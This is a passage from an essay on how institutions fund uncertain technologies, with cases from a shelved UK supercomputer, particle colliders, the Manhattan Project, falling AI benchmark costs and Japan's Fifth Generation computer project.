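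Soviet rocketry fits Qian and Xu's argument less well. Soviet planners knew from the V-2 that ballistic missiles were possible, but guidance and re-entry were still unsolved, and by Qian and Xu's logic they should have struggled with those problems. One likely reason they didn't is that failed tests are hard to hide. The trouble in these models comes from managers who hide that their projects are bad, and a chief designer can't hide an explosion from the state commission watching the test. Soviet missile designers also competed with each other. By the 1960s Korolev's rivals included Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, who each ran a design bureau and had his own patrons, so the system had some of the features of a polyarchy.

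Kornai listed 87 revolutionary innovations from the Soviet Union's lifetime, and 86 of them came from capitalist economies, according to *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020). This looks like strong support for the theory, but the capitalist world was also much richer and had consumers who could buy new products. Kornai's *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) also limited the claim to civilian products and allowed that socialist countries could develop new military ones. Soviet leaders' priorities may explain the contrast between rockets and computers as much as their way of funding projects does.

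A market economy doesn't guarantee discipline either, as the American air force showed with its nuclear-powered bomber. Guo and colleagues argue that big companies have the same weakness, because a head office with plenty of cash can't credibly threaten to abandon its own laboratories. They argue that a company should pay for its most uncertain research outside, jointly with other investors, so that it can withdraw. They found that drug companies with more research alliances also had more genuinely new drugs. That is only a correlation, and a company with a promising line of drugs may attract more partners.

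Microsoft's executives invested in OpenAI because they were behind Google. They don't seem to have worried that they would be unable to stop an in-house project, although the investment resembles cases where firms fund outside work for that reason.

### Britain shelves a supercomputer and then restores it

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host the country's first exascale computer, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, said in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* that Edinburgh had come out ahead in a "robust ranking exercise". The computer was to cost £800 million and start work in 2025.

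Labour won the UK election in July 2024, and on 2 August the new government shelved the University of Edinburgh's exascale supercomputer and a £500 million fund for AI computers. That week the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had accused the Conservatives of leaving a £22 billion hole in the public finances, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science’s HS2 moment*. The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the machine, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *University of Edinburgh’s vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

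Ten months later, on 11 June 2025, the same government changed its mind and promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh (UK Government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*).

The first project may never have passed every stage of approval. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* (2025) reports that the science ministry said its Conservative predecessors had promised the £800 million but never put it in the budget. Conservatives dispute this. If the ministry is right, one reviewer had publicly approved the project, but nobody had asked the second to review it.

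According to the technology news site DIGIT, unnamed officials gave the *Financial Times* another explanation, that the prime minister had dropped the project because it made "little strategic sense". That would be a disagreement about the payoff, but it is hard to reconcile with the same prime minister restoring the project at nearly the same price. Foreign competition doesn't explain the reversal well either. In May 2025 Mark Parsons, director of EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, showed the Foundation for Science & Technology (2025) slides listing three American exascale machines, one from 2022 and two from 2024, and a German one due that summer. Ministers could have known about most of this when they shelved the British machine.

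The timing of budgets is a better explanation. Ministers cut the project while they were looking for quick savings, and restored it in a Spending Review, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. A large project whose benefits come slowly is easier to cut when ministers need quick savings than when they are planning several years ahead.

The stop lasted ten months, but the delay is much longer. In November 2025 EPCC (2025) still hoped to have the computer running by mid-2027. By autumn 2026 EPCC (2026) expected to choose a supplier early in 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. It launched the formal purchase only at the end of July 2026, more than a year after funding was restored. The shelving explains only part of the delay, and ordinary procurement explains much of the rest. UKRI also decided that ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer,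 would close in November 2026, which leaves researchers without one for more than a year. Parsons called this decision inexplicable.

The delay had some benefits. EPCC expects to get newer processors than it would have had in 2025, and researchers have had time to adapt more of their programs to this kind of machine. The frame of the building was complete by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). Britain will probably get a better computer more than two years late for about the same money, so the cancellation saved very little.

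### The Texas collider and the Geneva collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a more expensive project, and Congress stopped it permanently. It would have sent protons around an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas and collided them at about 20 times the energy of the best existing machine. When President Reagan approved it in January 1987, officials put the cost at $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to $8.25 billion by 1991, partly because engineers had concluded that the magnets needed wider openings, and passed $10 billion by 1993.

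Congress had to approve funding for the Superconducting Super Collider every year. The House of Representatives voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House voted again to end it, by almost two to one, and the project was cancelled. By then it had spent about $2 billion and dug 23 kilometres of tunnel.

A project funded by annual votes needs repeated approval, much as a proposal in a hierarchy needs approval at each level. If the project's supporters have a 90% chance of winning each vote and need to win ten in a row, they will succeed only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. A project that most legislators usually like can therefore easily be cancelled before it is finished.

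CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gets its money under a 1953 treaty. Its member states pay in proportion to their national income, and a council of their delegates decides what to build. A government that dislikes one project must still pay its share of the cost unless it persuades the other members to reject the project or leaves the organisation.

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, with a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator. In 2001 a review found that it would cost about 480 million francs more. CERN postponed the opening, cut back other research and borrowed money. The collider first ran in 2008, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

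Dewatripont and Maskin's reasoning about sunk costs helps explain the two outcomes. In Texas, more than $8 billion remained to be spent, so the $2 billion already spent was a weak reason to continue. CERN's members faced an overrun of about 18% on a machine three years into construction, and finishing it was cheaper than abandoning it.

The approval rules don't fully explain why CERN's collider survived and the Texas one didn't, because the projects also differed. CERN already had a 27-kilometre tunnel and smaller accelerators to feed the new machine, while the Texas project started on open land. The European collider was designed for about a third of the energy and cost far less, so it might well have survived annual votes too. The treaty also gave CERN only partial protection, since Germany pushed for cuts to its budget in 1996 and got them.

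Congress also had respectable reasons to stop the project. The cost estimate had more than doubled in six years, and the government had received very little of the foreign money it had counted on, mostly from Japan. Some physicists, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, told Congress that the money would do more good in other fields. If the main purpose was to find the Higgs boson, another machine later did that for less money, though nobody knows what else the more powerful one would have found.

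The system CERN's members used would have protected a bad collider almost as well as a good one. When the collider's costs rose, much of the overrun came out of the budgets of CERN's other experiments.

### Founders who need nobody's permission

Some private companies have no second reviewer at all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with ten. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13.6% of the company, nearly all of it in special shares. Ignoring the few that other people hold, his share of the votes is

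(13.6 × 10) / (13.6 × 10 + 86.4) ≈ 61%

Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and Zuckerberg has voted them down.

In 2022 Meta's shareholders badly wanted to stop Mark Zuckerberg from spending so much on Reality Labs, the division that makes the company's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. It had lost about $10 billion in 2021 and was on course to lose nearly $14 billion in 2022. In October the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to limit this spending to $5 billion a year. By early November Meta's shares had fallen about three quarters from their 2021 peak. At most companies a fall that large would have endangered the chief executive's job.

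Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 employees that month but kept the project going. Reality Labs lost about $16 billion in 2023 and $19 billion in 2025. This is a soft budget constraint inside a successful private company. The division could expect more money because the one person who could cut its funding believed in it and had a very profitable advertising business to pay for it.

Gerstner's letter also asked Meta to spend less on data centres and other equipment. Around that time, as Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, Meta was ordering about twice as many AI chips as it needed for recommending videos, in case another need arose. It later used the spare capacity for its language models. With a veto, Gerstner might have ended years of losses on headsets, but also left Meta short of chips when it needed them.

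When several companies each have a founder with this much power, the industry works like a polyarchy, because one founder's support is enough for a bet to go ahead. DeepSeek's founder, who pays for the company through his own hedge fund, is another independent decision-maker in China.

Founder control doesn't explain who bet on language models first. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and could have ordered a very large one in 2020, but Google held off. Microsoft had no controlling founder, and its board approved a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 even though, according to Satya Nadella, Bill Gates warned that the company would waste the money.

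## Whether an inefficient first version is accepted

New machines usually work badly at first and cost too much, so whoever controls the money has to decide how much to infer about the technology from a poor first version.

### The learning curve

The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how costs fall in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). Each time the total number of aircraft of one type doubled, the labour needed to build the next one fell by about 20%. Other researchers have since found similar patterns in many products. As a formula,

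cost of the nth unit = first cost × n^−b

where b sets how steeply the cost falls. A 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32, since 2^−0.32 ≈ 0.8. Ten doublings lead to the 1,024th unit, which costs 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the first.

Suppose the first copy of a new machine costs 100 and the established alternative costs 30. A buyer who looks only at today's price declines. Another buyer might expect the cost to fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, so that the 42nd copy matches the alternative and later ones cost less. That buyer is betting about 520, which is how much more the first 42 copies cost in total than 42 of the old machines.

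The size of the bet depends heavily on the slope of the learning curve. If costs fall by only 10% per doubling, the new machine doesn't catch up until about the 2,750th copy, after the buyer has overpaid by roughly 14,800. Two buyers who both believe in learning curves can therefore disagree about the total overpayment by a factor of 28. The first few copies may not show which of them is right, because the fourth would cost 64 on one curve and 81 on the other, and ordinary early problems can easily hide that gap.

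A buyer may also accept a wasteful first version because the result is worth the money even if the price never falls. The American atomic bomb project, the most famous example of accepting inefficiency, was mostly a bet of this kind.

### Why enriching uranium looked impractical

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939. By September, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had published a theory showing that most of the fission occurred in one isotope, uranium-235. Isotopes are versions of an element with different masses. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A uranium bomb needs fairly pure uranium-235.

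Ordinary chemistry can't easily separate the two, so engineers have to exploit the difference in mass of about 1%. In gaseous diffusion, they pump a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The best possible gain from one pass is

√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

where 352 and 349 are the masses of the two kinds of molecule. Going from 0.7% to 90% means multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1,240. The number of passes is then at least

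ln 1,240 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,660

Any competent physicist in 1939 could estimate the industrial effort needed to make an atomic bomb. Bohr reportedly said it would mean turning the whole United States into a factory.

The published papers did not give the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in a secret memorandum that about a pound might be enough. The figure was far too low, but it led the British government to take the bomb seriously, and the British later shared their findings with the Americans. An American committee estimated 2 to 100 kilograms in November 1941, and a German army report of February 1942 estimated 10 to 100 kilograms. The two governments therefore had similar estimates, and both ranges included the amount used in the first uranium bomb.

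### The United States pays for several routes at once

In May 1942 American scientists had five candidate methods for making bomb material, three that enriched uranium and two that produced plutonium in reactors. James Conant, the chemist who oversaw the work with Vannevar Bush, thought pursuing them all might cost $500 million. All five looked about equally promising to him, but he expected some to finish six months or a year before others. He warned Bush that dropping any of them could mean "betting on the slower horse" without knowing it, and he feared that Germany was ahead.

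The project dropped the centrifuge method of enrichment in November 1942 because the machines kept failing. In June 1944 it added another method, thermal diffusion, which the US Navy had been developing. The table gives costs from the official history, Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), and what each plant was doing by the spring of 1945.

| Method | How it works | Cost to the end of 1945 | Enrichment |
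|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules in a liquid drift towards a hot pipe and rise | $16 million | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass through a barrier faster | $512 million | 0.9% to about 23% |
| Electromagnetic | Magnets bend a beam of lighter atoms more sharply | $478 million | about 23% to 89% |

All three plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The electromagnetic plant started first and was very wasteful. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the magnet coils. The first magnets short-circuited in late 1943 and had to go back to the factory. In the early months, only one part in 5,825 of the uranium that went in came out as product, and much of the rest splattered over the inside of the machines. At its peak, the plant employed about 22,000 people.

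Builders put up a U-shaped building half a mile long for the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had made a barrier that worked. The project had passed over thermal diffusion because it used enormous amounts of steam and could barely enrich uranium. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, realised that feeding even slightly enriched uranium into the electromagnetic plant would raise its output. A contractor had the first of 2,142 thermal columns running within three months.

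No single plant could have supplied a bomb on schedule, but the three in series produced about 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 89% uranium-235 by July 1945. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August contained 64 kilograms of uranium, some of it less enriched. The three plants cost about $16 million for each kilogram in that bomb. The whole project, including plutonium, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, nearly four times Conant's figure, and had employed about 129,000 people at its peak.

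Enriched uranium became much cheaper. Weapons-grade material cost roughly $16,000 a gram in 1945, and by the early 1960s the American government charged about $12. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because most of the wartime money went into buildings that could have gone on producing for years. The later savings came only from gaseous diffusion. The government shut the thermal plant in September 1945 and most of the electromagnetic one by the end of 1946. Centrifuges eventually replaced diffusion. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets had taken prisoner, helped redesign the centrifuge after the war, and modern ones use about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion needs.

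Early results were a poor guide to the best long-term method. In 1942 the centrifuge looked hopeless, and in early 1944 only the electromagnetic plant was producing anything. But Conant and Bush wanted one bomb before Germany had one, rather than a cheap long-term supply of uranium, so all three plants were useful to them despite being wasteful.

### Germany keeps its effort small

The German army took charge of uranium research in September 1939, a month before the United States set up a committee whose first budget was $6,000. German scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium, including thermal diffusion, which two German chemists had invented in 1938. Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, tested it on uranium in gas form, got no separation and gave the method up in 1941. Philip Abelson of the US Navy made it work by using a liquid. Harteck's colleagues moved on to centrifuges, which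 slightly enriched small samples from 1942.

Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed most of the research to a civilian council. On 4 June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer later wrote that the scientists asked for so little money that he suggested they take more. That autumn they told him to expect nothing for three or four years, and he gave up on a bomb.

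About 70 scientists worked on the German project in 1942, about 40 of them for more than half their time. The usual estimate of its total budget is 8 million marks, or about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent.

Historians have argued about the reasons. Robert Jungk, in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), and Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), suggested that Heisenberg and others held back on moral grounds. Draft letters by Bohr, released by his family in 2002, are evidence against this. In them, Bohr recalled Heisenberg telling him in 1941 that Germany was working on atomic weapons and that they would decide the war if it lasted long enough.

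Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of an Allied mission to investigate the German nuclear project, thought the Germans had failed to understand the bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose defended a version of this view in 1998. British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall as they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg first gave a calculation that greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Yet about a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture that was roughly right, and the German army's 1942 report had also included a sensible estimate of the amount needed.

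Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) gives the most convincing explanation of why Germany and the United States made different decisions about the atomic bomb. Walker found that officials in both countries asked in the winter of 1941–42 whether a bomb could affect the war, and that their scientists gave similar answers about the time and industry it would take. German officials expected the war to be won or lost before a bomb could be ready, while American officials planned for a long war. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men.

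Events supported the German estimate of the timing. The United States spent a thousand times as much as Germany and still tested its first bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered. In the simple decision rule, the payoff V was lower for Germany because success would be worth very little if it came too late. Fear of Germany raised V for the Americans.

Dislike of inefficiency is a weaker explanation, because Germany was paying for a very inefficient weapon at the same time. Michael Neufeld estimates in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) that the army's rocket programme, which built the V-2, cost about 2 billion marks. That is 250 times the uranium budget, for a missile that often missed. The V-2 had an advantage when officials were choosing what to fund because it flew successfully in October 1942, while the uranium scientists had only laboratory equipment to show.

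### When several bad attempts are better than one

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, worked out the general form of Conant's case for parallel routes in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Early estimates of cost and time are unreliable, and funding several approaches provides better information about which one to finish.

To take a simple case, suppose each route will take between two and six years, with every length equally likely and no connection between them. The expected time until the fastest of k routes finishes is

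2 + 4 / (k + 1) years

Pursuing one route takes four years on average, pursuing two at once takes three years and four months, and pursuing three takes three years. The third route saves four months, so it is worth adding only if those months are worth more than the route costs. They are not worth that much to a shopper waiting for a cheaper television, but they may be worth almost anything to a government that thinks its enemy is ahead.

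Nelson advised running the approaches in parallel while they are cheap, then dropping most of them before the expensive stage. Oak Ridge skipped the second step and built full-sized plants before anyone knew which would work, which was reasonable only because of the hurry. Parallel routes help less than the formula implies if they share a weakness, such as needing a material that none of them can get. They can also help more, because the formula assumes that the routes compete and leaves out the option of connecting them, which saved time at Oak Ridge.

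### Tolerating early failure

A funder who wants people to try new methods also has to think about what happens to those who fail. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) analyses this as a choice between a familiar method and an uncertain one. An invented example gives the idea. A scientist has two rounds, and the familiar method succeeds half the time in each. The new method has a 40% chance in the first round. If it works, it probably works for a good reason, and its chance rises to 80%. If it fails, the scientist goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes is

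new method: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02

familiar method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

Now suppose the funder cuts off anyone who fails in the first round.

new method: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72

familiar method: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A funder that punishes early failure makes the familiar method the better choice for those it funds, even when the new one would produce more. Manso concluded that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and sometimes rewards it, while paying well for later success.

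Manso's model is consistent with Dewatripont and Maskin's warning about funders who can't stop bad projects, because the failed method stops after the first round and only the scientist continues. A funder can therefore end a failed project and still support the scientist who worked on it.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested the idea on American biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, is lenient at the first renewal and phases out the money if it drops them. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, usually gives shorter grants for specific projects and is less forgiving at renewal. Hughes picks scientists who are already outstanding, which would bias a simple comparison. The economists therefore compared 73 scientists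 whom Hughes had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on government grants, and weighted the second group to resemble the first as it was before the appointments.

Judging by the comparison, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers after their appointments than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier work, and moved into newer topics. Manso's theory predicts this increase in both hits and flops.

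The study can't show that tolerance alone caused the difference. Hughes also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and it may have chosen them for promise that the weighting didn't capture. The scientists had all proved themselves already, so the result is weak support for being equally patient with everyone.

### From $4,500 to two cents

AI offers a recent example of an ability that was extremely expensive at first. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of a series of tests designed by the researcher François Chollet, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 solved 87.5% of the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with 30 to 60 cents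 for a person's time.

The table compares this with later scores. The last row comes from *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The other rows come from Vahdati and colleagues' survey.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| December 2024 | o3, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
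| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By early 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost of roughly matching o3's top score fell about 200,000-fold in 19 months. Vahdati and colleagues doubted that even the earlier 390-fold fall, to GPT-5.2 Pro, meant much, and attributed it mainly to fewer parallel attempts. They were partly right, because o3's extra attempts multiplied its cost by 175 and added only 12 percentage points to its score. But parallel attempts don't explain the later results, because DeepSeek's model beats o3's six-attempt score by 13 points at less than a thousandth of the price.

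The starting figure is also uncertain. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that ARC Prize had raised its estimate from about $3,000 per puzzle to closer to $30,000. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that o3's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which gave it an advantage. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% to 53%. Later models may also have seen the public puzzles, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with this kind of test.

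Vahdati and colleagues' survey contains a good example of judging a technology by its current price. They found that each tenfold increase in cost added about 15 percentage points, and concluded that reaching 100% this way would be prohibitively expensive. That relationship described the options available at the time, and a buyer could not have learned from it that the whole range of options would become cheaper within months.

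The same thing happened on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the rules limit the hardware competitors can use. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with four modest AI chips running for twelve hours. Because of the hardware limit, competitors can't have reached these scores just by spending more on each puzzle.

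### How fast AI gets cheaper

One test could be unusual, so economists have tried to measure the price of a fixed level of ability more broadly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, calculating cost as the tokens each model used multiplied by the price per token. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year on science and mathematics questions. After they removed the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, a factor of about three remained, which they credit to better algorithms. For software tasks, they had only 13 data points in their main sample and couldn't rule out that the cost hadn't fallen.

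An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, found much faster falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that they counted tokens, because newer models often write far more of them before answering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the algorithmic part of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate rests on two tests and a small set of open models over a short period.

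*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) covered a longer period, February 2024 to October 2026, using prices on a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. The price of a given quality fell by 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. Buyers switched to new models that offered more ability per dollar, while companies rarely cut the price of models already on sale. In a recent example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task only two months later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

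These figures allow a rough check against Wright's curve. Weekly use of the marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion, nearly 14 doublings, while the price of a given level of quality fell to about 4% of where it started. That is a fall of about 21% per doubling, almost exactly Wright's figure for aircraft. The match is partly luck, since this is one marketplace and low prices also cause heavy use. Aircraft prices fell because workers got faster at building the same aircraft, whereas AI prices fell because developers learned to make small models do what large ones had done. Epoch AI describes one method, distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning.

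An expensive first model can be useful even if hardly anyone can afford to run it, because its outputs can be used to train a cheaper successor, a process called distillation. But the company that pays for the first model may not get the benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue halves within twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share. A rich rival can sometimes do well by waiting, as with Google and GPT-3.

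Companies that always want the best model don't see their bills fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. High scores became expensive again when ARC Prize introduced a third test, made of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000, and 99.9% for $19,000 when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

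### First versions that stay inefficient

Success stories make it look wiser than it is to accept an inefficient first version and wait for it to improve. Researchers fit learning curves to products that sold for years, and a machine whose costs never fell usually leaves no long price record.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% finished on or under budget, 8.5% also finished on time, and 0.5% met their targets for budget, time and benefits. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for computing projects, 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms.

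These numbers measure how accurate the forecasts were, not whether a technology got cheaper. The atomic bomb project went far over budget and still gave its backers what they wanted. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be lucky, because people then start worthwhile projects that the truth would have scared them away from. Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested this on 2,062 projects in 2016 and found that in about 78% of them the benefits did not make up for the extra costs. An actor who expects a first version to improve should therefore assume a higher C than the plan gives, and should not count on V turning out higher than planned.

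Flyvbjerg explains the contrast between nuclear and solar power by the size of the unit. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so its makers get thousands of chances to learn. The price of panels fell from about $106 a watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, according to Our World in Data. A nuclear power station is a huge project that workers assemble on site, and designs and safety rules often change before the next one. France built 58 reactors with one state utility and fairly standard designs, which should have been ideal for learning. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactor and the last. Later studies with better accounts found a smaller rise.

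The source of the waste also matters. At Oak Ridge, the gaseous diffusion plant lost money to leaky seals, poor barriers and inefficient pumps, which engineers could improve one at a time. The electromagnetic plant had a more basic problem, because charged atoms repel each other, so a dense beam spreads out and the isotopes mix again. Raising output mostly meant adding machines and people to run them, which left little room for the cost per gram to fall.

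The best sign that a technology's price will keep falling is that it has already begun to fall, at constant quality and without a subsidy that explains it. The evidence is more convincing if several independent producers have achieved this. By these standards, the price of answers from an AI model of a given ability is on a learning curve. Training the next leading model looks more like building a nuclear reactor, because each is a very large project that differs from the last, and there are few to learn from.

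Even if a new technology's cost really does fall, it may not catch up, because the alternative can get cheaper too. In the example at the start, if the old machine's price fell from 30 to 15 while the new one was improving, the new one would catch up at about the 360th copy instead of the 42nd. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran into this problem when ordinary computers overtook the special hardware it had built.

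## Reacting to a rival, and Japan's Fifth Generation project

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced plans for a "fifth generation" of computers to delegates from more than a dozen countries. These machines would understand speech and reason with stored knowledge, and Japan hoped to have a prototype in about ten years. By the end of 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community all had large new computing programmes, which politicians often presented as answers to Japan.

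These programmes shared some of the Japanese project's aims but differed greatly from it in their technical choices, which suggests that fear of a rival does not determine which technology an actor bets on.

### Why Japan wanted an original computer

For most of the 1960s and 1970s Japan was trying to catch up with IBM, the American company that dominated the computer market. According to *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis on Britain's response to Japan, one government project produced a design compatible with IBM's so that Japanese companies could compete for IBM's customers. In 1971 MITI, the trade and industry ministry, tried to merge the six main Japanese computer makers into three. When they refused, it paid them to do research in pairs. By the end of the 1970s Japan was second only to the United States in computer chips.

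MITI then had to decide what government projects were for once there was little left to copy. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, described the change in an article that an American official in Tokyo summarized in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). National projects were to make scientific contributions of their own, with the risks that involved, instead of helping industry catch up.

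Foreign critics also accused Japan of living off other countries' ideas. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited in 1982, wrote that year that the project would refute this charge (quoted in Shapiro 1992). The charge had some basis, since the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric in June 1982 for trying to buy IBM's secrets.

In the simple decision rule, MITI's payoff V included prestige as well as future sales. A better IBM-compatible computer might have been the safer investment, but it would have earned none of that prestige.

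### Programs written as logic

An ordinary program lists the steps a computer should take. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer finds answers by deduction. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed in the 1970s. Here is a complete Prolog program:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
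```

The program contains two facts, that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui. It also contains a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. A user can then ask for Hana's grandchildren by typing `grandparent(hana, W)`. The computer makes three logical inferences: it applies the rule, finds that Hana is a parent of Ken, and finds that Ken is a parent of Yui. It then answers that W is Yui. The same program can also find Yui's grandparents, although nobody wrote any steps for working backwards.

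MITI's planning committee started work in 1979 and held more than 100 meetings. It considered supercomputers, databases and workstations, among other things, and settled on two aims: knowledge processing and parallel processing (using many processors on one problem). Logic programming seemed to serve both. Its facts and rules are a natural way to write down knowledge, and because they don't fix the order of the steps, many processors could in principle work on different parts of a deduction at once. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, also explained in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that he thought logic programming extremely well suited to handling human language.

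The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the committee had no real alternative, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". That is a little too generous, because American AI researchers were getting useful results with another language, Lisp. But choosing Lisp would have meant following the Americans again.

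Hewitt (2009), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, also raises an objection of principle, arguing that deduction can't account for computation in general. When many processors send each other messages, the result can depend on which message arrives first, and nobody can deduce the order of arrival from the program. This mattered for the Fifth Generation project because the plan was to run logic programs on hundreds of processors.

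### Eleven years of building

In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up a research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). It began with about 40 researchers, all under 35, whom the companies lent for three years at a time. The target was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The best Prolog systems at the time ran at about 40,000 LIPS.

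| Stage (fiscal years) | Budget | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a workstation for running a form of Prolog |
| 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Smaller PSI models, several of them linked into one parallel machine, and the language KL1 |
| 1989–92 | ¥24.6 billion | Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs) with hundreds of processors, an operating system and trial applications |

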